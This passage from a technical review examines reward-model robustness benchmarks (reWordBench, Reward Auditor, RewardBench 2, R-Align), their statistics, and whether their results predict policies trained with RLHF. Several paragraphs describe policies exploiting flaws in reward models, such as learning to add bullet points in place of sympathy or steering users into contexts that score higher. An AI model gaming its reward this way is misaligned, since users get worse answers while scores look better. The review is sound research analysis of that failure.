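On Chat Hard, the penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy caused by the edits, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on edited text but fell by 4.2 on unedited text, so more than half of the reduction came from doing worse on unedited text. On Safety, the smaller drop reflects no improvement, because the penalty lowered accuracy on both. The gains on Chat and Reasoning are more convincing, since most of the reduction there came from higher accuracy on edited text.

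Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy after the edits measures quality better than original accuracy, which may reflect overfitting to the benchmark. The boxed answers show that such overfitting can happen. It doesn't explain the Safety result, which they attribute to the lack of explicit safety examples in HelpSteer2.

A poor model can also look stable if a benchmark reports only the drop in accuracy. QRM 8B lost only 2 points when the mathematics formats were swapped, but it started at 55%, barely better than guessing. Skywork 8B lost about 22 points and was still far more accurate than QRM 8B after the swap. A benchmark should therefore report accuracy before and after each edit, as well as the flip rate, which can't be calculated from those two figures.

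On Chat Hard, the penalty reduced the drop from paraphrasing only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, although paraphrasing was the one edit used in training. The drop from other edits fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. One possible reason is that the benchmark paraphrases both the prompt and the responses, whereas training paraphrased only responses (paraphrasing prompts had worked less well in early trials). Paraphrasing might also blur the subtle difference that makes one Chat Hard response better, in which case the model would be right to change its ranking.

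The drop for paraphrases grew slightly larger on Reasoning. It's unclear which items this figure covers, because Reasoning consists of code and mathematics, and the paper's list of edits excludes both from paraphrasing.

### Causal rubrics

The paraphrase penalty only rewards similar scores, so a reward model can satisfy it by ignoring differences that should matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes training on those differences as well. A language model first lists the attributes that determine how good an answer is, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one attribute, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

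Such rewrites usually change other things too. If an answer to the egg question explains why ten minutes is enough and how to cool the egg, and the inaccurate rewrite just says "two minutes", the better answer is also longer, so the reward model could learn to prefer longer answers.

To prevent this, Srivastava and colleagues attach the same two answers to an unrelated question, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and train the reward model to call the result a tie. If length adds b to the margin on every question, training on the tie pushes b towards zero, while training on the original question still teaches the model to prefer the accurate answer. The tester doesn't need to know in advance that length is the problem. However, a reward model could fit both examples by favouring length only when an answer is on topic. It is also debatable whether two irrelevant answers should tie if only one of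 them is harmful.

Srivastava and colleagues kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranked incorrectly or with low confidence. They report that their method was more robust than the alternatives on reWordBench and raised average accuracy on the original RewardBench by up to 5.4%. Making a reward model more stable therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy as much as the paraphrase penalty did. The method still depends on the language model's list of attributes, and training can't correct errors in that list.

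### Testing whether a fall in confidence is real

reWordBench counts changes in accuracy, so it misses a margin that shrinks without changing sign. Reward Auditor, the procedure by Zang and colleagues, measures confidence instead, meaning the Bradley–Terry probability of the preferred response. An earlier section described how it turns the drops in confidence into a paired effect size and a statistic t. A sign-flip test then estimates how often chance would produce a t this large, and a final step adjusts for the number of edits tested.

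The sign-flip test assumes that if an edit has no systematic effect, confidence that fell by 0.10 on a pair could just as easily have risen by 0.10. Suppose five pairs have drops of 0.10, 0.06, 0.04, 0.03 and −0.01. There are 32 ways to assign plus and minus signs to these five sizes. Only the observed signs and all plus signs give an average at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

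With hundreds of pairs there are too many combinations to list, so the procedure samples B of them at random. If c of the samples give a t at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1). Adding 1 to both c and B prevents a p-value of zero and keeps the false positive rate within the chosen limit.

This test flips the signs of the drops, which assumes that their distribution is symmetric around zero when the edit has no effect. The paper states this assumption in one place but says elsewhere that the test needs no assumption about the distribution. Confidence scores can easily violate symmetry. If a reward model's confidence starts at 0.98, it can rise by only 0.02 but fall by 0.98. A few large falls could then balance many small rises, so the drops would average zero but be very lopsided. Using t makes the test less sensitive to this problem when there are many pairs.

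### Correcting for many tests

An audit of 26 reward models with ten edits requires 260 tests. If no edit affected any model, a significance threshold of 0.05 would still produce about 13 false alarms. Zang and colleagues limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among significant results.

They adapt a standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With L tests and a target rate of 5%, it finds the largest k for which at least k of the p-values are no greater than 0.05 × k / L, and declares those results significant. Suppose that ten edits give one reward model these p-values:

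| Edits to | p-values |
|---|---|
| Responses | 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030, 0.300 |
| Prompts | 0.019, 0.200, 0.400, 0.600, 0.800 |

For k = 4 the limit is 0.020, and four p-values are below it. For k = 5 the limit is 0.025, and still only four are below it. The standard procedure therefore declares four results significant.

The adapted version divides each limit by the estimated probability that an edit in that group has no effect. If this probability is 0.5 for edits to responses and 1 for edits to prompts, the limits for k = 5 are 0.050 and 0.025. Five p-values now pass, including the 0.030. The limits are thus looser for groups where effects seem common. The estimates have to be reasonable for this to work, because one that is too low would cause more false alarms.

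### Auditing 26 reward models

Zang and colleagues applied ten edits to RM-Bench, five to the prompts and five to the responses. They tested 26 reward models, including classifiers, judges and language models trained by Direct Preference Optimization, whose probabilities can serve as scores. The table summarises the results on chat questions. A larger effect size means a more consistent fall in confidence.

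| Edit | Applied to | Models with a significant fall | Largest effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks or other emphasis | Prompt | 2 | 0.31 |
| Spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 | 0.25 |
| Random username | Prompt | 12 | 0.51 |
| Random web link | Prompt | 13 | 0.53 |
| Typos | Prompt | 11 | 0.39 |
| More length and detail | Responses | 4 | 0.77 |
| Markdown structure | Responses | 9 | 0.91 |
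| Synonyms | Responses | 20 | 0.45 |
| Translation | Responses | 22 | 0.74 |
| Translation, length and Markdown together | Responses | 11 | 0.70 |

According to the paper's text, 21 reward models failed on edits to both prompts and responses. Its table shows 22 models with at least one significant fall in confidence, but only 15 with falls for both kinds of edit. Either way, most of the models lost confidence on at least one type of edit, most often synonyms and translation.

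The audit includes three generations of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1, and the newer versions were not clearly more stable. The number of edits with significant falls went from eight in the original to six in each successor, but the effect size for synonyms rose from 0.38 to 0.44 and then 0.45.

### Did the edits preserve quality?

The translation result is hard to interpret because the audit translates the responses but not the question. A user who asks in English may receive two answers in a language they can't read. Both are nearly useless to that user, so an evaluator that preferred one with 90% confidence before translation might reasonably become less confident. Translating the question too would be a fairer test of whether reward models judge equally well in other languages. The paper cites work by Gureja and colleagues (2024) on this subject.

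The judges in the audit had explicit instructions to ignore language, style, formatting and length, so a drop in their scores after translation is easier to call a mistake. Scores dropped for all three judges, with effect sizes of 0.14 to 0.24, compared with 0.4 or more for most of the classifiers. The classifiers had no such instructions, so the comparison doesn't establish that judges are inherently more stable.

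Replacing words with synonyms can also change the meaning, because few words have exact equivalents. The paper is inconsistent about this: it first describes the edits to responses as preserving the core meaning, but then attributes the poor results for synonyms and translation to changes in that meaning. If these two edits do change it, lower confidence may be justified.

Lengthening a response adds content, which can make it better or worse. A language model that expands "Boil the egg for two minutes" into a detailed guide might repeat the wrong time more confidently, or it might correct it. An edit to the preferred response could also add an error. People would have to compare the edited responses again to distinguish these changes in quality from a real fault in the reward model.

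### What the statistics leave out

Reward Auditor tests only for falls in confidence. When Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, the newest of the three Skywork models, scored responses with added Markdown, its confidence in the preferred response rose, with an effect size of −0.49. The table doesn't mark this as significant, although it marks a fall of only 0.17 for the same model. If an edit is neutral, a large rise violates invariance as much as an equally large fall, though it is less worrying if the only concern is whether the model picks the right response. A two-sided test would detect both rises and falls.

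Besides the mismatch of units described earlier, the tolerance for small effects has the problem that it can depend on which reward models are compared. In an experiment with trained policies, covered in the next section, Zang and colleagues set the tolerance to the largest effect that was not statistically significant among ten reward models. Adding a model with noisy scores could therefore raise the tolerance and let a different model pass. A limit chosen in advance, such as a fall of 2 percentage points in average confidence, would avoid this.

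The two benchmarks can also give different results for the same reward model. Skywork 27B was one of the less stable classifiers in reWordBench, where neighbouring-key typos lowered its accuracy from 83% to 66%. In Reward Auditor, it had no significant fall on any of the ten edits. One reason may be that reWordBench puts typos in the responses as well as the prompt. The different measures may also contribute, since a paired effect size can be small even when a model's reactions are strong but erratic.

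In the audit, reward models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety, which the paper attributes to more objective criteria. But reWordBench found some of its largest drops in performance on code, using edits designed to exploit how programs look. A reward model that is stable under general edits may therefore still be unstable under edits aimed at a particular weakness.

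In the audit, the correlation between sensitivity to prompt edits and sensitivity to response edits varied by type of question. It was 0.90 on safety questions that call for a refusal, 0.47 on chat, and a statistically insignificant 0.38 on mathematics. The same edits also exposed more problems on RewardBench's chat questions than on RM-Bench's.

### Edits found by search

Each benchmark uses the same edits for every reward model. Wu and colleagues expected that edits chosen for a particular model would do more damage. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested such edits on four reward models, two of them from Skywork's newer V2 series. For one type of edit, an automated search made small wording changes to both responses until the reward model reversed its preference. The search found reversals for all four models.

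Searching for rewordings that reverse a reward model's judgement can reveal weaknesses that a fixed benchmark misses, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them. If 5% of harmless rewordings reverse the model's judgement of a certain pair, a benchmark that tries one rewording will usually find no problem. A search that tries 50 independent ones has a 92% chance of finding at least one reversal.

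The paper's figures can't show that rate, because its set of edited pairs contains only successful reversals. The reward models' accuracy on this set is 0% by construction, so it isn't comparable with the 73% or 59% in reWordBench. To compare reward models, a tester would need to give each search the same number of attempts and report how many pairs it reversed.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also proposes repairs that leave the reward model's weights unchanged. One learns a correction to the score from patterns in the model's internal activations. Across the four models and two datasets, it restored the correct preference in 21% to 82% of the reworded pairs. It also reversed up to 15% of the previously correct judgements on unedited pairs.

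The search is biased towards rewordings that aren't neutral, because it runs until the preference reverses, and making the better response worse is one way to reverse it. In one of the paper's examples, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better, and the preferred response gently suggests other ways to cope with stress. The reworded version opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to". The advice is much the same, but some readers would find the new tone flippant. People who haven't seen the original pair should therefore judge the reworded pair before a tester counts the reversal as the reward model's mistake.

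## Whether test results predict the behaviour of trained policies

The experiments so far measured how changes in context or wording affect a reward model's scores. Developers care about this mainly because the scores shape a policy. It follows from the formulas that some score changes cancel during training and don't affect the policy. How much the others matter has to be tested by experiment, and reWordBench and Reward Auditor each report one such test.

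### Offsets that cancel

Suppose that a user profile adds the same amount b to the score of every response to a question. In the first section's formula for the best policy, this multiplies the weight of every response by e^(b/β). The number Z is the sum of all the weights, so it grows by the same factor:

π*(y | c, x) = π_ref(y | c, x) · e^(r/β) · e^(b/β) / (Z · e^(b/β)).

The two factors cancel, so the best policy is the same whether b is 0 or 100. Best-of-n is also unaffected, because adding b to all n scores doesn't change which one is highest.

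Another common training method samples a group of responses to one prompt and rewards each by its advantage, which is its score minus the group's average (often divided by the group's standard deviation). Without that division, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give advantages of +1, 0 and −1. If a profile lowers all three scores by 1.4, the average also falls by 1.4, so the advantages stay the same.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in several of the experiments below, doesn't need a group. It trains a second network to predict the score that the policy will get on each prompt, and works with the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Once this network has learned the offset, the difference no longer contains it. Before then, a response may look good only because its user belongs to a high-scoring group. This adds noise but doesn't favour any response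 on average. The average push that b gives to the policy's weights is

Σ π(y) · b · ∇log π(y) = b · ∇Σ π(y) = 0,

where ∇ is the rate of change as the weights change. The result is zero because the probabilities always add up to one.

Wu and colleagues found that some edits barely affect accuracy but change the raw scores drastically, which they warn may make reinforcement learning unstable. The formulas suggest that shifting all responses' scores by the same amount will make training noisier without teaching the policy anything wrong.

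The cancellation fails if a developer transforms the scores first. Suppose two responses score 1 and 0, and the developer uses the sigmoid function σ to convert scores to a range from 0 to 1. The converted scores are 0.73 and 0.50, a difference of 0.23. If a profile adds 4 to both original scores, the converted scores become 0.993 and 0.982, and the difference shrinks by about 95%, to 0.011. Capping scores at a maximum can have a similar effect.

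### When an offset matters

Offsets also matter when a developer compares scores across prompts. Some developers score a large pool of conversations and fine-tune the policy on those above a single cut-off. Suppose that two groups of users receive equally good responses, but the average score is 0 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, and that scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off of 1 keeps 16% of the conversations from the first group and 31% from the second. If the groups are the same size, the training data contain almost twice as many conversations from the second group as from the first.

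Offsets between prompts can also weaken training when a developer divides scores by their standard deviation across a batch of different prompts. If responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and the offsets have a standard deviation of 2, the overall standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. Dividing by it shrinks every margin to 45% of its original size. If the penalty for straying from the starting model stays the same, this is equivalent to multiplying the penalty's coefficient, β, by 2.24, so the policy learns less from every prompt in the batch.

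In a long conversation, the policy's replies become part of the context for later ones. Suppose that a reward model scores every response 1 point higher once the user has mentioned feeling anxious, and that asking "How do you feel about this?" raises the chance that the user does so from 20% to 60%. If training gives earlier replies credit for later scores, asking adds 0.4 points on average to the next reply's score, however good the advice is. With β at 0.5, the best policy's odds of asking would be e^0.8, or 2.2, times what they would be without the offset. The offset no longer cancels because the policy can influence its later context. This calculation describes the best policy, and whether real policies learn to do the same is an empirical question.

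### What a margin shift does to the policy

As shown earlier, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of one response against another by e^(margin / β), so margin shifts don't cancel. A margin shift of 0.4 changes the odds by a factor of 2.2 when β is 0.5, and by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, when β is 0.05, a value that *RewardBench 2* uses in its training experiments. Actual training stops well short of this optimum, but the effect has the same direction.

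The table compares how different changes in the scores affect three ways of using a reward model.

| What a context does to the scores | Best-of-n | Best policy under the formula | One cut-off for all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same amount to every response | No effect | No effect | More responses pass |
| Doubles every margin | No effect | Same effect as halving β | Different responses may pass |
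| Swaps two low-scoring responses | No effect | Small effect if both are already rare | No effect unless one crosses the cut-off |
| Puts a different response first | Different winner | Different favourite, if the starting model finds both equally likely | May have no effect |

These predictions assume that the policy receives the same context as the reward model. If the reward model receives a user profile and the policy doesn't, the policy can't adapt to the user. It can only learn from the average margin over the users who ask each question. Suppose a reassuring answer scores 0.9 higher than a direct one for distressed users and 0.1 lower for driven ones. If the two groups are equally common, the policy is trained as if the reassuring answer scored 0.4 higher for everyone.

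A context can also affect training without changing any ranking. In a 2025 paper that *RewardBench 2* cites, Razin and colleagues found that a reward model's performance in RLHF depends on both its accuracy and the variance of its scores for the policy's responses to a prompt. The formula for the best policy suggests why. If we start from the untrained model and gradually increase 1/β, the average score rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores under the current policy. A reward model that gives almost the same score to every response therefore provides little to learn from, even if it ranks them perfectly. A context that halves every margin cuts the variance to a quarter, so the policy would improve more slowly for users with that context, even though the flip rate is zero.

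Variance and margins matter only for responses that the policy writes. A large shift in the margin between two test responses won't affect a policy that never produces anything like either of them.

### Choosing responses with a more stable reward model

Wu and colleagues tested whether a more stable reward model leads to better responses. They compared a model they had trained to score paraphrases alike with a standard model trained on the same ratings. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3 generated 64 responses to each of the 2,985 RewardBench prompts and 3,000 from UltraFeedback, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. In a further experiment, they fine-tuned the language model on each reward model's selections and then sampled one response per prompt. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged which response was better.

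Responses selected with the more stable reward model won more often in every setting, with a win rate of up to 59%. Policies aligned with the reward models also won 60% to 80% of comparisons with the original language model, so the selection improved the responses. The more stable model had been less accurate on the unedited RewardBench, so for these two reward models, accuracy after the edits predicted the quality of the selected responses better than the usual accuracy did.

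Judges often favour longer responses, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The win rates were 58% and 57% for the two best-of-64 settings and 52% for fine-tuning. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 pairs, so the margin of error is about 6 to 10 percentage points, and the 52% on its own is compatible with no advantage.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement is due to stability. Unlike the standard model, the stable one was trained on paraphrases, and the more varied text may have helped in other ways. A comparison with the model trained by data augmentation, which used the same paraphrases without the penalty, would help to separate these effects. Llama-3-70B-Instruct also both wrote the paraphrases and judged the results. If it gives higher ratings to its own phrasing, a reward model trained to accept such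 phrasing might have an advantage.

This experiment used ordinary, unedited prompts, so it suggests that training for stability can improve a policy's typical responses. It doesn't measure whether the policy helps a user who makes typos as well as one who doesn't, which a wording benchmark might seem to predict.

### Training on perturbed data

Zang and colleagues trained policies on edited text. From the 26 reward models in their audit, they chose five with low risk and five with high risk, where risk is how much the edits lower a reward model's confidence. They used each of the ten to train two policies with PPO, starting from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B.

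The researchers trained one policy in each pair on clean prompts and the other on prompts with typos, stray usernames and the other edits from the audit. For the second policy, they also instructed the model to write training responses with features such as added length or Markdown. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers on logic, accuracy and depth, with instructions to ignore style, format and language. For each reward model, the researchers measured the share of comparisons won by the policy trained on perturbed data.

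Across the ten reward models, the rank correlation between risk and this win rate was −0.881. The perturbed data barely harmed policies trained with low-risk reward models but made those trained with high-risk ones considerably worse.

This is the most direct evidence that a sensitivity test can predict something about training, but the correlation overstates how precise the prediction is. Choosing models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation easy to obtain. If all five low-risk reward models did better than all five high-risk ones, but the order within each group was random, the expected rank correlation would still be −0.76, and the correlation would be about as strong as the reported one nearly 10% of the time. The result supports a difference between very stable and very unstable reward models. Developers more often have to choose between models with similar scores, and the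 result provides little evidence about whether the audit can rank those.

The two groups may also differ in size. The four reward models in the audit that had no significant falls in confidence on chat questions have 13 to 34 billion parameters. The five with the most significant falls all have 7 or 8 billion. If the ten models in the training experiment follow this pattern, size could explain part of the correlation.

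The audit and the training used the same kinds of edits and the same chat questions from RM-Bench, so the correlation applies to edits that the tester has anticipated. One could test whether the audit predicts anything broader by auditing the reward models on typos and usernames, and training the policies on other edits and questions.

Each policy competes only with its own clean counterpart, so the outcome measures how well training withstands perturbed data, not how good the policy is. A reward model that gave every response the same score would appear perfectly robust, because neither of its policies would learn anything and each would win about half of the comparisons. Comparing all the policies with one common opponent would reveal that such a reward model is useless.

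Another gap in the instructions to GPT-5, the judge, is that they tell it to ignore language. Some of the audit's edits translate the responses, but GPT-5 would not mark down a policy that learned to answer English questions in another language, even though human users would object. The researchers set the tolerance for small effects after the results were in, but it doesn't affect the correlation.

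### What accuracy benchmarks predict

There is more evidence on whether a reward model's general accuracy predicts the quality of the policy. This evidence shows how far a fixed test can be trusted when the policy changes during training, though it doesn't directly concern sensitivity.

*RewardBench 2* is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. The paper also had 113 reward models each pick one of 16 candidate responses (best-of-16) to the questions in seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. One language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote all the candidates. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its picks was 0.87.

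Benchmark scores were much weaker predictors of results in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained policies with 17 of the reward models, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 of a policy trained on similar data without a separate reward model.

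Some reward models with high benchmark scores were much less useful for training a policy. They had started from a different model than the policy had, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares an ancestor with Tulu 3 8B SFT but was trained differently. Performance also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different collections of prompts, but the starting model had a larger effect. Repeating the training with a weaker penalty did not close the gap.

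One likely reason for the difference between the two uses is that best-of-16 only presents responses from an unchanged language model. In reinforcement learning, the policy moves towards whatever scores well, so the reward model has to judge responses unlike those in the benchmark. The researchers also reported the best policy saved during training for each reward model. This is a reasonable way to compare what is achievable, but it can hide cases where a policy improved at first and later learned to exploit the reward model.

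A sensitivity test probably has the same limits. Margin shifts measured on an untrained model's responses should predict the results of best-of-n sampling better than they predict the behaviour of a policy after long training. Scoring the policy's own responses under both contexts at several stages of training would show whether the shifts grow.

How well a test predicts behaviour also depends on which outcome is measured. *RewardBench 2* has a section called Ties, with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should prefer every correct colour to every wrong answer without strongly preferring red to green. Scores on this section correlated less with best-of-16 results than scores on most other sections. The paper points out that the seven tests don't measure this skill, so the weak correlation doesn't show that the skill is unimportant. Similarly, a reward model's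 sensitivity to a user's background could be unrelated to results in mathematics and still determine how the policy treats different users.

### Six reward models and a personal benchmark

*Personalized RewardBench* comes closer to this question by measuring whether a policy's answers cover the points that a particular user cares about. It used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO training, with a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Another language model graded the answers against each user's list of points. The table orders the reward models by their average benchmark accuracy over the three subject areas. Without selection or training, the policy's average grade was 0.136.

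| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Grade with best-of-16 | Grade after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the outcome is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two older personal benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. The paper concludes that its benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

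Six reward models are too few to show that benchmark accuracy predicts how trained policies behave. If the two were unrelated, a correlation of 0.37 or more would still occur about a quarter of the time. The paper reports narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but these reflect the number of test questions, not the number of reward models.

InternLM2 1.8B accounts for most of the mismatch. It was barely better than guessing on the benchmark, yet came second in both uses. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9. Leaving out a reward model because it doesn't fit would be unjustified, but the size of the change shows how little we can conclude from six models.

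The paper also reports normalised discounted cumulative gain, which gives more weight to the top of a ranking. With six models, about two thirds of the maximum score comes from putting the right model first, and InternLM2 7B happened to come first every time. This helps explain why the values of 0.92 and 0.93 look far more impressive.

Two of the policies had lower grades after PPO than before. Grades with the same reward model also differed greatly between subjects. With Skywork V2 8B, they were 0.36 on lifestyle questions, 0.04 on the arts and 0.02 on society. The researchers set the penalty for straying from the starting model to zero, and without that penalty the formula for the best policy puts no limit on how strongly the policy can exploit a high score. Some of these runs may have collapsed for that reason, so repeating them could change the ranking.

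The reward models had no user profile in the benchmark's main test, so we can't tell from the correlations whether a reward model that responds more appropriately to a profile would train a more attentive policy.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, investigated why reward models with similar accuracy can train very different policies. They studied reward models that write an explanation before choosing between two responses. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had accuracies within 1 percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers then used each one to train a policy based on Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got worse on tests of science, coding and general ability, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B continued to improve.

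The researchers suspected that RRM-32B often chose the right response for a bad reason. In their illustration, a user upset about a failed presentation gets two responses, one sympathetic and the other a cold lecture on anxiety. The reward model picks the sympathetic response because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair and checked whether the judge's explanation gave the same main reason. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the reason didn't match in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Lai and colleagues then compared two measures with the average results of the trained policies. The correlation was 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy, depending on the benchmark, and 0.92 to 0.96 for the share of verdicts with both the right choice and a matching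 reason.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the correlations come from only seven reward models and depend heavily on one of them, RRM-32B. Among the other six, for which the paper gives full policy results, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for accuracy with a matching reason. Accuracy with a matching reason is still the better predictor, but ordinary accuracy is much more informative than the full set suggests. Two of the seven had also been trained to match reference explanations from Gemini 3 Pro, so accuracy with a matching reason partly reflects how closely a reward model's reasoning resembles Gemini's.

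The training comparison gives some further support. Lai and colleagues trained some judges by rewarding any correct verdict, and others by rewarding correct verdicts only when they came with a matching reason. The policy scored an average of 53.9 before training. With judges of 14 billion parameters, it reached 59.4 using the first kind of judge and 61.7 using the second. With judges of 8 billion parameters, it reached 57.6 and 59.7. The second kind of judge led to a higher score at both sizes, but it isn't clear how much the results would vary between repeated runs.

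A classifier reward model produces no explanation, so this check won't work on it. A paired test might serve the same purpose. If a classifier scores the sympathetic response higher because of its bullet points, removing them should shrink or reverse the margin. Changes in wording and format could show which of a model's correct rankings depend on features that a policy can easily exploit. This could plausibly explain why stability might predict training results, but it needs to be tested separately.

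### How to test the effect of personas and goals

The experiments on personas and stated goals in earlier sections don't establish whether reward model scores predict how trained policies behave. Harry and colleagues' claims about trained policies rest on score shifts that may be offsets, which would cancel in training. Demir and colleagues found a bonus for tailored responses that wouldn't cancel, but they measured it in only one reward model. Testing whether greater sensitivity leads to greater differences in treatment requires several models.

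A suitable experiment would first measure the margin between two kinds of answer sampled from the policy before training. In the earlier example about ghosting a friend, these would be the reassuring and direct answers. If the starting policy writes each kind half the time under all three profile cards, and β is 0.5, the formula predicts the following results.

| Card in the prompt | Margin of the reassuring answer | Predicted share of reassuring answers after training |
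|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.2 | 60% |
| Distressed user | 0.9 | 86% |
| Driven user | −0.1 | 45% |

The researchers would train policies with many reward models and compare these predictions with the policies' answers to new questions. People who don't know which reward model was used would classify the answers. The main outcome would be how much more training changed the policy's answers for some users than for others, because the starting model may already treat users differently. Each reward model would need several training runs. The researchers should compare all the policies at the same distance from the starting model, so that they don't mistake the effect of a longer run for a more sensitive reward model.

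The reward models should cover the whole range of sensitivity and share the policy's starting model, given the drops *RewardBench 2* found when the starting models differed. If the true correlation between sensitivity and behaviour is 0.5, detecting it with 80% probability at the usual significance threshold requires about 29 reward models. Six or ten would be enough only if the relationship were very strong.

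A cheaper design would alter copies of a single reward model in known ways. One copy could add 1 point to every score when the prompt describes a distressed user. Others could add 0.35, 0.7 or 1.4 points only to reassuring answers to those prompts. If adding the same amount to every answer to a prompt has no effect on training in practice, the first copy should train the same policy as the unaltered reward model, apart from ordinary variation between runs. The others should train policies that reassure distressed users more as the added amount increases. Because the copies would differ only in the shifts the researchers chose, differences in model size or training data couldn't explain the result.

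The same approach works for stated goals. Researchers would train policies with reward models that differ in how many pairs they rank correctly under both goals, then measure how often each policy's answers suit a goal that never appeared in training. Including some prompts with an irrelevant goal would show whether the policy had learned to use goals when they matter or to react to any text placed before the question.
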